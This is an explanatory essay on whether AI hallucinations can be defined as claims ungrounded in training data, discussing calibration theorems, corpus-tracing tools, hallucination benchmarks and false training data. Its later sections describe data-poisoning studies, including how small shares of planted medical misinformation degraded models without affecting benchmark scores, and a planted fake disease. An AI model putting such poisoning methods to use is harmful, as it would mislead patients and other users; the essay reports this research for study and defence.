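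The developers of these chatbots do not publish their training data, but a dissertation title usually appears in library catalogues, on CVs and in other people's references, so the models had very probably seen the correct title. Wikipedia attributes the invented answer in its Tesla example to missing data, which doesn't fit this case. Liu and colleagues point to evidence that models also fail on information that is in their pretraining data but not properly emphasised.

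Under direct statement and entailment, all three titles are hallucinations, since no document gives them and they contradict the documents that give the real one. Statistical support is a more lenient standard. Kalai has worked on online algorithms, so the corpus makes a title like ChatGPT's plausible, although it hardly makes that exact title probable. The claim that J.K. Rowling was the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* has the strongest statistical support. In a large corpus, her name appears with the book far more often than Scholastic's does, probably including in sentences such as "Rowling published the third book in 1999". Someone who counted associations, or matched words while ignoring their meaning, would call the answer grounded. Entailment avoids this error because it depends on what the documents mean.

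Defining grounding as entailment, with a derivation required, works for both the Erdős solution and the wrong dissertation titles. Defining it as direct statement works only for the titles. Statistical support works poorly for both, but it is needed for facts that nobody could derive.

### Facts seen once and facts never seen

No rule connects most people's names with their birthdays, so someone who has not read or heard the date can only guess. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as inequalities, which a model can work out. They proved that a calibrated model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a certain rate, even if its training corpus contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem in 2025 to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know".

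1. Count the facts that occur exactly once. If a corpus contains N training examples, each with a question and its answer, the singleton rate is the number of questions that occur in just one example, divided by N. Examples answered with "I don't know" add to N but do not count as singletons.
2. Use this rate to estimate what is missing. Take one example out of the corpus at random and look for its question among the rest. One will fail to find it exactly when it was a singleton, so the singleton rate is the chance that an example is new compared with all the others. It is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example from the same source will be new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.
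3. Apply calibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in the source of its training data. If people in that source nearly always answer questions about birthdays, the model will also nearly always answer them, including those about people it has never encountered.
4. Consider what it can answer. For an unseen person, the training data favours no date over any other, so the model will be right about once in 365 times.

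It follows that the model gives false answers at about the singleton rate. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that any training method, with a probability of at least 99 percent, produces a model with

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term δ measures miscalibration. For all answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total frequency in the source. If the two totals differed after pretraining, scaling these probabilities up or down would reduce the training loss, so pretraining tends to keep δ small.

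### The birthday example in numbers

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million correct statements of birthdays, with one each for 20 million people and twenty each for 4 million better-known people. The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20 percent, because it is measured against the number of statements, although 83 percent of the people appear only once.

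If users ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the source mentions them, about 80 of every 100 questions will concern someone in the corpus. A model with a perfect memory gets all of these right, including those about people mentioned only once. The theorem uses the number of these singletons to estimate how much the model has never seen, and does not imply that the model forgets them. The other 20 questions concern people missing from the corpus, so the model guesses and is nearly always wrong.

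In the formula, 2/364 is 0.005 and the term with N is 0.015, so the guaranteed minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is 0.18, slightly below the 0.20 of the informal argument. The minimum falls quickly in smaller corpora. With one million statements it is about 0.08, and with ten thousand the formula guarantees no minimum above zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model for the large corpus would make errors in at most 20.1 percent of cases, so the rate need not be much higher than the minimum.

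Abstention can bring the error rate down to zero, but only by making the model less calibrated. A model that answers correctly for everyone in the corpus and says "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors. But in the source, people always answer these questions, so the model gives "I don't know" a fifth of its probability where the source gives it none. Its δ is therefore 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate, so the formula no longer sets a minimum error rate above zero. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Developers can later train a model to abstain, although most tests of AI systems reward guessing.

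The result also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from an unchanging source, that users ask their questions in the same proportions, and that each fact has a single wording and no connection with any other fact. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real-world messiness might lower the minimum hallucination rate. The theorem also does not explain many familiar hallucinations, such as invented references. Books and articles usually appear in a corpus several times, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model should invent them, and suggest that it may lack the capacity to store them all.

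*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes two conclusions from the original theorem. The first is that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate once the unseen share of facts exceeds a small error term, and the second is that its hallucination rate is roughly equal to that share. Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) support the second conclusion, with hallucination rising roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. When Miao and Kearns gave extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples, calibration could become significantly worse, and in some cases the hallucination rate fell by half.

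### What the theorem implies for the 2023 definition

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but note that their bound also holds if hallucinations are defined as output not grounded in the training data. The argument is that the theorem's corpus contains only truths, so a false answer cannot be grounded in it. This is correct if "grounded" means directly stated in the corpus or entailed by it, because truths never entail a falsehood. It is also correct for statistical support in the special case of birthdays, where the corpus makes every date equally probable, but not for grounding in the causal sense.

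The two definitions differ on lucky guesses. If users ask the model 100 million questions about birthdays, it will guess about 20 million times and be right about 55,000 times. Kalai and colleagues don't count these correct guesses as hallucinations, because they are true. But the corpus supports them no better than it supports the wrong guesses, so they are ungrounded under the training-data clause. That seems reasonable, because a user who asked the same question again would probably get a different date.

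As with the invented Tesla figure, the statistical reading of "confident" would exclude all the model's guesses, because a calibrated model that knows nothing about a person's birthday can give each date a probability of about 0.003. The tone reading would include them if the model stated them flatly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek's chatbot three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if it knew, and received 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each without a hedge. (He was born in the autumn.)

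### Likely truths that nobody has stated

The theorem assumes that every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but if it held in science, discovery would be practically impossible. Someone who knows which compounds have a certain property can guess better than chance whether an untested one has it. The guess is not in the corpus and does not follow from it, so only statistical support could ground it.

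Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, adapt the theorem to such cases. Between the facts in the corpus and the mass of arbitrary claims, they place a frontier of conjectures that the data makes plausible without settling. Each has a probability of being true, given the data, that lies between two limits, α and β. For a model that puts forward conjectures from this frontier, they prove that

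α/(1 − α) ≤ expected truths / expected falsehoods ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every conjecture has a probability of 0.5 of being true, the model will make one discovery for every falsehood on average, and at a probability of 0.1 it will make one for every nine. A model that draws on the frontier therefore cannot make only true conjectures.

The researchers tested their account by changing the training data and comparing the resulting models, the kind of experiment that influence functions are meant to replace. They trained language models to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired regulatory activity. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on sets with more singletons, or facts seen once, recovered more of these answers in both fields and in two model families.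 Singletons therefore predict discoveries as well as false birthdays. The diversity of the training data did not explain the effect, which weakened when repeated training made the models less well calibrated.

Applying the 2023 definition to such conjectures requires deciding how probable a claim must be, given the training data, to count as grounded. If the threshold is 0.5, the claim that a proposed material exists is ungrounded at a probability of 0.3, even if a laboratory later confirms it, and grounded at 0.6, even if the material turns out not to exist.

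## Checking an answer against open and closed training data

A single document can show that a training corpus states an answer, but showing that the answer is a hallucination under the 2023 definition requires establishing that no document in the corpus states it in any wording. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its language model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which comes to 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Checking one document every second without a break would take about 100 years. If "grounded" means entailed, the check must also cover claims that follow only from two documents taken together, and the corpus contains about 5 × 10¹⁸ pairs of documents.

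Software can search a corpus of this size for strings of text in seconds, but the definition is about claims. For most chatbots, outsiders can't even run this search, because only the company has the corpus.

### Tracing errors to pretraining data

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models 10,923 prompts on nine kinds of task, from programming to biographies. Software split the roughly 150,000 responses into single claims and checked them. The researchers defined a hallucination as a claim that conflicts with established knowledge or with a supplied text, so this stage did not involve training data. They then searched pretraining corpora for some of the false claims and sorted the errors into three classes. The last column of the table applies the 2023 definition, with "grounded" taken to mean "directly stated".

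| Class | What the pretraining data contains | Hallucination under the 2023 definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | Yes, unless the data also states the error |
| B | An incorrect fact, or a fact that misleads out of context | No, if a document really makes the claim |
| C | Neither | Yes |

An error can belong to both class A and class B. If a corpus contains news articles that say Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya, the answer "Kenya" belongs to both. A developer who finds that an error is in class A therefore knows that the correct answer was in the training data, but still has to check whether the error is also in class B to find out whether the model's answer was grounded.

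The programming task produced the most B errors. Ravichander and colleagues took 1,085 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and asked the models for Python code. They checked every package the code imported against PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and counted missing names as hallucinations. They then traced the packages invented by eight of the models. Only one of the eight, OLMo, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, had a published pretraining corpus, Dolma. For Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models, they searched public collections of web text in place of the unpublished training data.

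| Model | Corpus searched | Invented names found there |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma (its own) | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 (stand-in) | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 (stand-in) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 (stand-in) | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText (stand-in) | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The numbers are so small that one name more or less would change Llama-3-70B's result by over three percentage points. The searches also covered different corpora, so the table does not show that Llama-3-70B copied more of its inventions than OLMo did.

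A bigger problem is that a name can appear in the training data without supporting the model's claim. The names include "my_class", "yourapp" and "your_project_directory", which programmers use as placeholders in examples. A tutorial that contains "my_class" does not claim that anyone can install a package of that name. Ravichander and colleagues read the matching documents for five packages per model and found that some names belonged to a file in the programmer's own project, some to a function inside another package, and some to a program in a different language. In such cases the document may be correct, and the model has taken the name out of context.

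Some of the names were not errors. One explanation was that the index lists a package under a different name. For example, two Llama models used "rest_framework", the name programmers use to import a popular web toolkit that PyPI lists as "djangorestframework". Code that imports "rest_framework" will run if the toolkit is installed.

The search is more informative when it finds nothing, because a document that recommends a package has to name it, and the name has only one correct spelling. A claim about Tesla's revenue, by contrast, could be worded in hundreds of ways. The 45 names that did not turn up in Dolma are therefore fairly good examples of ungrounded output. The check is still incomplete, because Dolma is a pretraining corpus and does not include post-training text. For Llama-3-70B, the eight names missing from C4 could easily occur elsewhere in Meta's undisclosed data.

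### Invented meetings and senators' colleges

In another task, Ravichander and colleagues asked models about "the famous meeting" of two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche's birth. OLMo accepted the premise in 66 percent of cases and GPT-4 in almost none. The researchers took 100 invented meetings each from OLMo, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. They put a meeting in class B if a single document contained both names, which was rare, and in class A if the corpus gave both people's dates of birth and death, each in a document with the person's name.

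A document containing both names would be weak evidence that the corpus describes a meeting, since any long list of famous Europeans might include them. The absence of such a document is much stronger evidence that the corpus doesn't describe one, because a text about the meeting would almost certainly name both people. For errors in class A, dates in the corpus also show that the two could not have met.

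In the third task, the models had to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no, but the models often named a senator and misstated where he or she had studied. In the 500 cases the researchers analysed, the stand-in corpus for the Llama models commonly contained a Wikipedia article with the senator's real education, so these errors were in class A.

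To put an error in class B here, Ravichander and colleagues required text that entailed the false claim, not just a document that mentioned both the senator and the wrong college. They checked a sample of ten documents that mentioned both. This tests meaning, as the 2023 definition requires, but ten documents cannot show that the claim is absent from the training data. If one in 20 of the relevant documents makes the false claim, a random sample of ten will miss it about 60 percent of the time. The same caution applies to OLMo's summaries of news articles, where the researchers sampled ten documents for each checkable fact that OLMo had added from outside the article and found no evidence for any of those facts.

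Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for facts as the models had stated them, not for facts that the corpus only implies. They also did not test whether removing a document would have prevented an error. The models they studied are old, and newer ones may invent fewer packages, but it is still hard to tell whether a matching string supports a claim, whichever model made it.

### OLMoTrace and the meaning of a match

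*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with the model's complete training corpus, including the text used in post-training. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of about 450 tokens.

The speed comes from an index called a suffix array. One can picture it as a list with an entry for every position in the corpus. Each entry consists of all the text from that position onwards, and the list is in alphabetical order. To find the longest passage in the corpus that matches the beginning of an answer, the software looks up where the answer would stand in the list. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest beginning with it, just as the closest spelling to a missing word in a dictionary is next to the gap. The tool then proceeds as follows:

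1. It repeats the lookup from each token of the answer. It keeps runs of whole words that do not cross the end of a sentence and drops any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run.
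4. It merges overlapping runs and highlights them in the answer.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the question and the answer.

In one example, an OLMo model writes that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool highlights the words and shows documents that contain them, often with the address of the original web page. This is a good way to confirm that a particular answer is grounded, but the user has to read the passage in context and judge whether the source is reliable. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the documents are not supporting evidence for the answer and that nobody should assume they caused it.

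A highlight can cover a sentence that no document contains. Suppose a model writes "Friedrich Nietzsche met James Watt in Glasgow". One document in the corpus might contain "Friedrich Nietzsche met James" followed by a different surname, and another might contain "met James Watt in Glasgow" in a sentence about a fellow engineer. The two runs overlap, so if both survive the second step, the tool merges them and highlights the whole false sentence. A user would have to open the documents to notice that neither contains the full sentence.

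A true claim can also be split between two matches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of models, illustrates the tool with a short biography of Celine Dion. One match ends with "Born on March 30, 1968, in", and the next begins "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada". Dion was born in Charlemagne, and a large corpus surely contains that fact, but neither match contains the claim. If the model had named a different town, the first match would have been the same. The review nevertheless says that the process identifies and attributes memorised content, which a match this short cannot establish.

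The absence of a highlight proves even less. The second step discards most matches, so text without a highlight may still occur in the corpus word for word. A document may also make the same claim in other words, and even small changes can interfere with matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of how well OLMoTrace finds the source of code after its variables and functions are renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, because few contained a changed name. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, each new name interrupted the match, and the remaining fragments occurred in many unrelated documents. On these longer snippets, a rival method scored 30 to 45 points higher on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

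Searching the whole corpus has clear advantages over searching Dolma alone. When an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one of the model's calculations, that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, in the post-training data. Someone who searched only the pretraining data might have concluded that the model had worked this out itself.

Better software could search for meaning instead of exact words, but it would still miss some documents. Suppose it finds each document that supports a claim with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If 20 documents support the claim, the software is practically certain to find at least one. If only one document does, the software will miss it a tenth of the time and wrongly report that the answer is ungrounded. An empty search is therefore good evidence that the corpus lacks a well-known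 fact, but much weaker evidence that it lacks an obscure fact that would appear only once. People are most likely to suspect a model of guessing about obscure facts.

### HalluLens and closed models

Researchers without access to the training corpus cannot check arbitrary answers against it, but they can choose questions for which they think they know what it contains. Bang and colleagues, whose definition of hallucination refers to training data, built HalluLens on the assumptions that developers of advanced models train on Wikipedia and that no training corpus contains information about things the researchers have just invented.

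One test uses the first assumption for short answers. A language model writes 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The questions are spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty, and the tested model should answer all of them. A second test has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. Software splits each response into claims and compares them with Wikipedia alone, because a search of the whole internet might turn up facts newer than the model. The third test uses the second assumption. Its questions are about 8,000 species and medicines whose names combine parts of real ones, and 1,950 businesses, events and products whose names language models made up. The tested model should say it has no information about them.

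Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024. The table gives results for five of them, in percent. The first three columns come from the short-answer test, and the last two show how often a model treated an invented thing as real.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Correct overall | Accepted mixed names | Accepted made-up businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
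| Llama-3.1-405B | 57 | 27 | 32 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 45 | 53 | 66 | 19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20 | 50 | 40 | 67 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57 | 56 | 19 | 60 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 81 | 17 | 95 | 78 |

GPT-4o answered the most questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to about 43 percent of all questions. Llama-3.1-405B gave wrong answers to only 12 percent, but it declined to answer more than half. Claude 3 Sonnet declined just as often, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. In longer texts, Wikipedia supported 71 percent of GPT-4o's claims, the highest share of any model, and 57 percent of Llama-3.1-405B's.

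A model that declines a question about a Wikipedia page missing from its training corpus is behaving correctly, but HalluLens counts a false refusal. A more serious problem, which arises even when the corpus includes the page, is that HalluLens accepts support from anywhere in the training data but compares answers only with Wikipedia. If Wikipedia gives the right date for a battle and 50 other web pages in the corpus give the wrong one, a model that repeats the wrong date has support, yet the test marks it as hallucinating. The test also marks a true claim in a long answer as hallucinated if the model learned it from a newspaper and the retrieved Wikipedia passages don't mention it.

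These two tests therefore measure agreement with Wikipedia, much as a test of factuality would. Agnimo and colleagues, who reused them, more cautiously call Wikipedia a proxy. It is a reasonable proxy for comparing models, because a wrong answer to an obscure question is more often a guess than a copy of somebody else's mistake, but it cannot establish that a particular answer has no support in the training data.

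The assumption about invented things is safer, because the researchers checked the names against databases or with a web search. But even an invented name can carry information. A Claude model, when asked about the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, replied that the plant was a flowering plant native to Mexico and that it could not confidently say more. The second word of the name honours the botanist T. S. Brandegee, who collected in Mexico, where real species named after him grow. No document describes the plant, but the corpus makes Mexico a sensible guess. If statistical support is enough for grounding, that part of the answer is grounded, even though the plant does not exist.

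Agnimo and colleagues point out that the third test measures whether a model fails to abstain and does not directly identify invented statements. A cautious sentence about *Koponeniella* counts the same as a page of false details. Passing the test also does not show that a model recognised an invented item as invented. The Gemma models, for example, refused to give information about any medicine, real or invented.

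### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models as of May 2025. Five of the 100 criteria concern the training data: its size, its languages, the subjects it covers, whether an outside party has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for others to reproduce it. On average, the companies met 15 percent of these five criteria. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met none. IBM met all five, the software company Writer met two, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size.

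The last three release their models' parameters for anyone to download, which people often call open AI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, accordingly warns that openness does not guarantee transparency. An outsider can run these models and read off their token probabilities but has no corpus to search. Wan and colleagues suggest that lawsuits over copyright discourage companies from revealing their data. IBM's score shows that a company can nevertheless choose to do so. (The index covers only companies, so it leaves out the Allen Institute.)

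A high score would not always help someone check an answer either. Someone who knows that a corpus has 15 trillion tokens, mostly English and partly about finance, still does not know whether it contains Tesla's revenue. Only the last two criteria matter for this purpose, since they let someone search the corpus or rebuild it.

The European Union's AI Act now requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover all stages of training. Providers name the large public datasets they used and describe the rest in general terms. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. They give the total amount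 of text only as one of three very broad ranges.

According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of late 2026, every model in the HalluLens study is still within this transition period. Providers that do not comply risk a fine of up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

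The summaries will not let an outsider apply the 2023 definition. If a provider lists a financial news site, readers learn that the corpus contains text from that site, but not whether it contains the article with Tesla's revenue. A site missing from the list may still be among the other 90 percent of domains. The European Commission chose not to require a list of individual works, partly to protect trade secrets, and the EU's AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular text. The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they took content from a given domain, but this would still not show whether the corpus contains a particular claim. The rules are mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, and a list of sites may be enough for that.

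The summaries could still strengthen tests such as HalluLens, for example by confirming that a provider used Wikipedia. Developers could check much more, because the core of OLMoTrace is open source and works for any model whose operator has the full training data. For outsiders, the most useful entry may be when a provider collected its web text. If collection ended in June 2025 and none of the other training data is newer, the corpus cannot contain a report of Tesla's revenue for the following quarter. If a chatbot gives a figure for that quarter without searching the web, the figure did not come from such a report, though it may repeat an analyst's forecast.

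## When the training data itself is false

Under the 2023 definition, an answer that repeats a false claim from the training data is not a hallucination, because it is grounded in that data. Someone who relied on the answer and later discovered the error would probably call it one, and readers raised this objection on the talk page in April 2023. The problem would remain even if a developer published its entire training corpus, along with software that could find every document supporting a given claim. Outsiders could then apply the definition without guessing what a model had learned from, but the results would still look wrong wherever the corpus contained falsehoods.

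Bang and colleagues accept this conclusion in HalluLens, where content "supported by any part of the training data" does not count as a hallucination. They still list contradictory training data among the causes of hallucination, because it can lead a model to say something that agrees with neither source. If one report gives Tesla's revenue as $13.6 billion and another gives $14.2 billion, a model can repeat either figure without hallucinating. If it answers $13.9 billion, it is hallucinating, even if that figure is closest to the truth.

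The rule is coherent, and Bang and colleagues would still record copied errors as failures of factuality. But a corpus taken from the web can support claims that contradict each other. Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, is larger than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes). According to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, it supplied over 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3. Developers filter such archives, but what remains is likely to include both pages that describe the moon landings and pages that say NASA staged them. Under the rule, neither a chatbot that affirmed the landings nor one that denied them would then be hallucinating.

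The problem gets worse if "grounded" means entailed. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so a corpus that both affirms and denies the moon landings would also ground any invented figure for Tesla's revenue. Requiring the supporting documents to be consistent with one another would prevent this, but pages that deny the landings could easily be consistent with one another, so their claim would still count as grounded. "Hallucination" would then mainly cover inventions too specific for anyone to have written down, such as a false title for a particular dissertation.

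### Misconceptions that many people share

Common misconceptions get into a corpus even if the developer collects it perfectly, because people write what they believe. TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin and others released in 2021, consists of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If enough web pages contain this claim, a model may repeat it with high probability and no hedge, and the 2023 definition will not count the answer as a hallucination.

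Bang and colleagues say that people often mistake TruthfulQA, a test designed to catch false answers, for a hallucination test when it measures factuality. They also consider it saturated, because its questions are now in training data, and they criticise it for penalising models too heavily and for containing some wrong reference answers. If a model was trained on TruthfulQA, including its wrong reference answers, and confidently repeats one, the definition does not count this as a hallucination, because the answer is grounded in training data.

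### A phrase from a scanning error

Scanning errors can add falsehoods to a corpus that no one wrote. When two 1950s papers from the journal Bacteriological Reviews were scanned, the process joined the word "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. This produced "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase's later use in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. It appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

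To find out which models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", the researchers gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. In one test of GPT-3.5, all of the 17 most likely completions were the phrase. The researchers compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl. They could not check this directly because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its training data.

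The test shows that these models had stored the phrase, but not that they would tell a user such a technique exists. A model that continues a 1950s passage as the faulty scan does may only be reproducing a document. The case also shows that a document can differ from its copy in the corpus. The phrase is grounded in the training data because it appears in the scanned text, but a reader of the printed journal would not find it. Developers could filter out text containing the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also remove articles like theirs, which explain the mistake.

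### Machine-made errors that return as training text

"Vegetative electron microscopy" became more frequent in the 2020s, and some screening software now treats it as a possible sign that a machine wrote the paper. Models have plausibly helped spread the phrase to new papers, which web crawlers can collect for the next corpus. Snoswell and colleagues call it a "digital fossil" and warn that such errors can perpetuate themselves. They do not trace a particular sentence from a model's output through a publication into a later corpus, so this loop is a likely but unproven explanation for the phrase's persistence.

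Such a loop would change whether a claim counts as a hallucination under the 2023 definition. A model hallucinates when it invents a claim that has no support in its training data. If someone publishes that claim and a developer adds the publication to the next corpus, a model trained on that corpus can make the same claim without hallucinating, even though the evidence for it is no better.

The same thing may have begun happening to Wikipedia's own example. In 2023, its article on hallucination gave $13.6 billion as a figure a chatbot might make up for Tesla's revenue. A corpus collected since then may well contain a sentence with both the revenue and the figure, and a search for matching text would find it even though the editors were only illustrating an error.

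### Planted medical falsehoods

People can also put falsehoods into training data deliberately, which researchers call data poisoning. Alber and others simulated this in a study in *Nature Medicine*. They found that even a small amount of false medical information in a training dataset can produce a harmful model, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a short summary by a US government agency.

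According to TechSpot, the researchers started with the Pile, a widely used training dataset, and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these 60 topics. In altered copies, the researchers replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant information in one field with misinformation. Models trained on these copies produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

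The researchers then reduced the false text to 0.001 percent of the training data, and over 7 percent of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. TechSpot does not give the error rate for models trained on unaltered data, so this figure gives little indication of the size of the effect. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the study's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content. This appears to be a different measure from the share of incorrect answers. The altered models scored about as well as the others on five standard medical tests, so the tests did not reveal the problem.

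Under the 2023 definition, not all of the resulting errors are hallucinations. A false answer on a targeted topic is grounded if it repeats a claim in the planted text. A false answer on another medical subject has no planted document to support it, so it is a hallucination unless the claim appears on another page in the training data. The planted text caused both kinds of error, and either could harm a patient who follows the answer.

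Unlike an experimenter, who can alter a dataset directly, an outsider has to get false text past the developers' selection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that this is feasible through the open web as well as through established sources such as Wikipedia, which most earlier research had considered. They also stress the need to estimate how much planted text remains after filtering. If even one document containing a false claim remains, a model that repeats the claim is not hallucinating under the definition.

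### A disease invented to test chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to see whether language models would repeat it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team released two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) in early 2024. That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

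Copilot probably took its answer from the blog posts by searching the web, although news media often presented the story as a lesson about training data when they took it up in 2026. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates the start of the experiment to March 2024 and Copilot's answer to 13 April. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April, so Copilot cannot have taken its answer from the preprints. The blog posts may have been online by 13 April, and Copilot could have found them immediately through a web search, whereas developers usually need months to train and release a model.

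Copilot may also have had no text about the disease. Its quoted remark would suit almost any unfamiliar disease, so a model could write it from the name alone. Gemini's mention of blue light is stronger evidence that it had such text, because nothing in the name suggests blue light. However, some of the questions put to the chatbots had already mentioned it. Chatbots that gave the disease's name when a user had described only symptoms must have got it from a source other than the question.

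In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström tells Feltman that she designed the experiment with Common Crawl in mind, but she also mentions that chatbots now take information from the internet in real time. The published accounts do not establish whether any particular answer about the disease drew on training data or a live search. Asking the models the same questions with web search switched off would have helped to distinguish the two. When Straight Arrow News later checked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, all three said the disease was not real, but either newer training data or a search that found the news coverage could explain this.

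Under the 2023 definition, if a chatbot learned about bixonimania in training, its answer is grounded and is not a hallucination. If it found the blog posts by searching and its training data contained nothing about the disease, its answer is a hallucination on a literal reading, even though it reported its source accurately. Bang and colleagues also accept support from the prompt, which includes search results, so neither answer is a hallucination under their rule.

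The preprints also make it hard to apply the rule about "any part" of the training data. One of them states that the entire paper is made up. That preprint supports the existence of bixonimania if the rule applies to single sentences, but not if it applies to whole documents, because the disclaimer negates the paper's claims. But To Vima reports that the medical journal Cureus published a paper citing the disease and later retracted it. A corpus collected before the retraction could contain that paper, which treats the disease as real.

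A model that learned about bixonimania in training could still hallucinate about it. One chatbot reported that the disease affects one in 90,000 people. If neither the team's texts nor any later document gives that figure, the figure is a hallucination under the 2023 definition, though the disease is not.

### Reliable data, weighted sources or truth

One could try to repair the definition by requiring reliable training data, weighing sources against one another, or requiring answers to be true. Each repair adds a standard from outside the training data, which the clause about training data was meant to avoid.

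Requiring reliable data would rule out the posts about bixonimania, but someone has to decide which sources are reliable, and a good reputation is not enough. The publisher Elsevier at first defended "vegetative electron microscopy" as a valid term and only later issued a correction. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, a curated database of medical literature, contains outdated treatments. People can discover that a source is unreliable only by comparing it with the facts or with another source they already trust more.

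Weighing sources looks more promising, because one can start by counting documents, which requires nothing but the corpus. Each document d gets a weight w(d), and the support for a claim is its share of the total weight:

support = Σ w(d) for documents that make the claim / Σ w(d) for documents that make or contradict it

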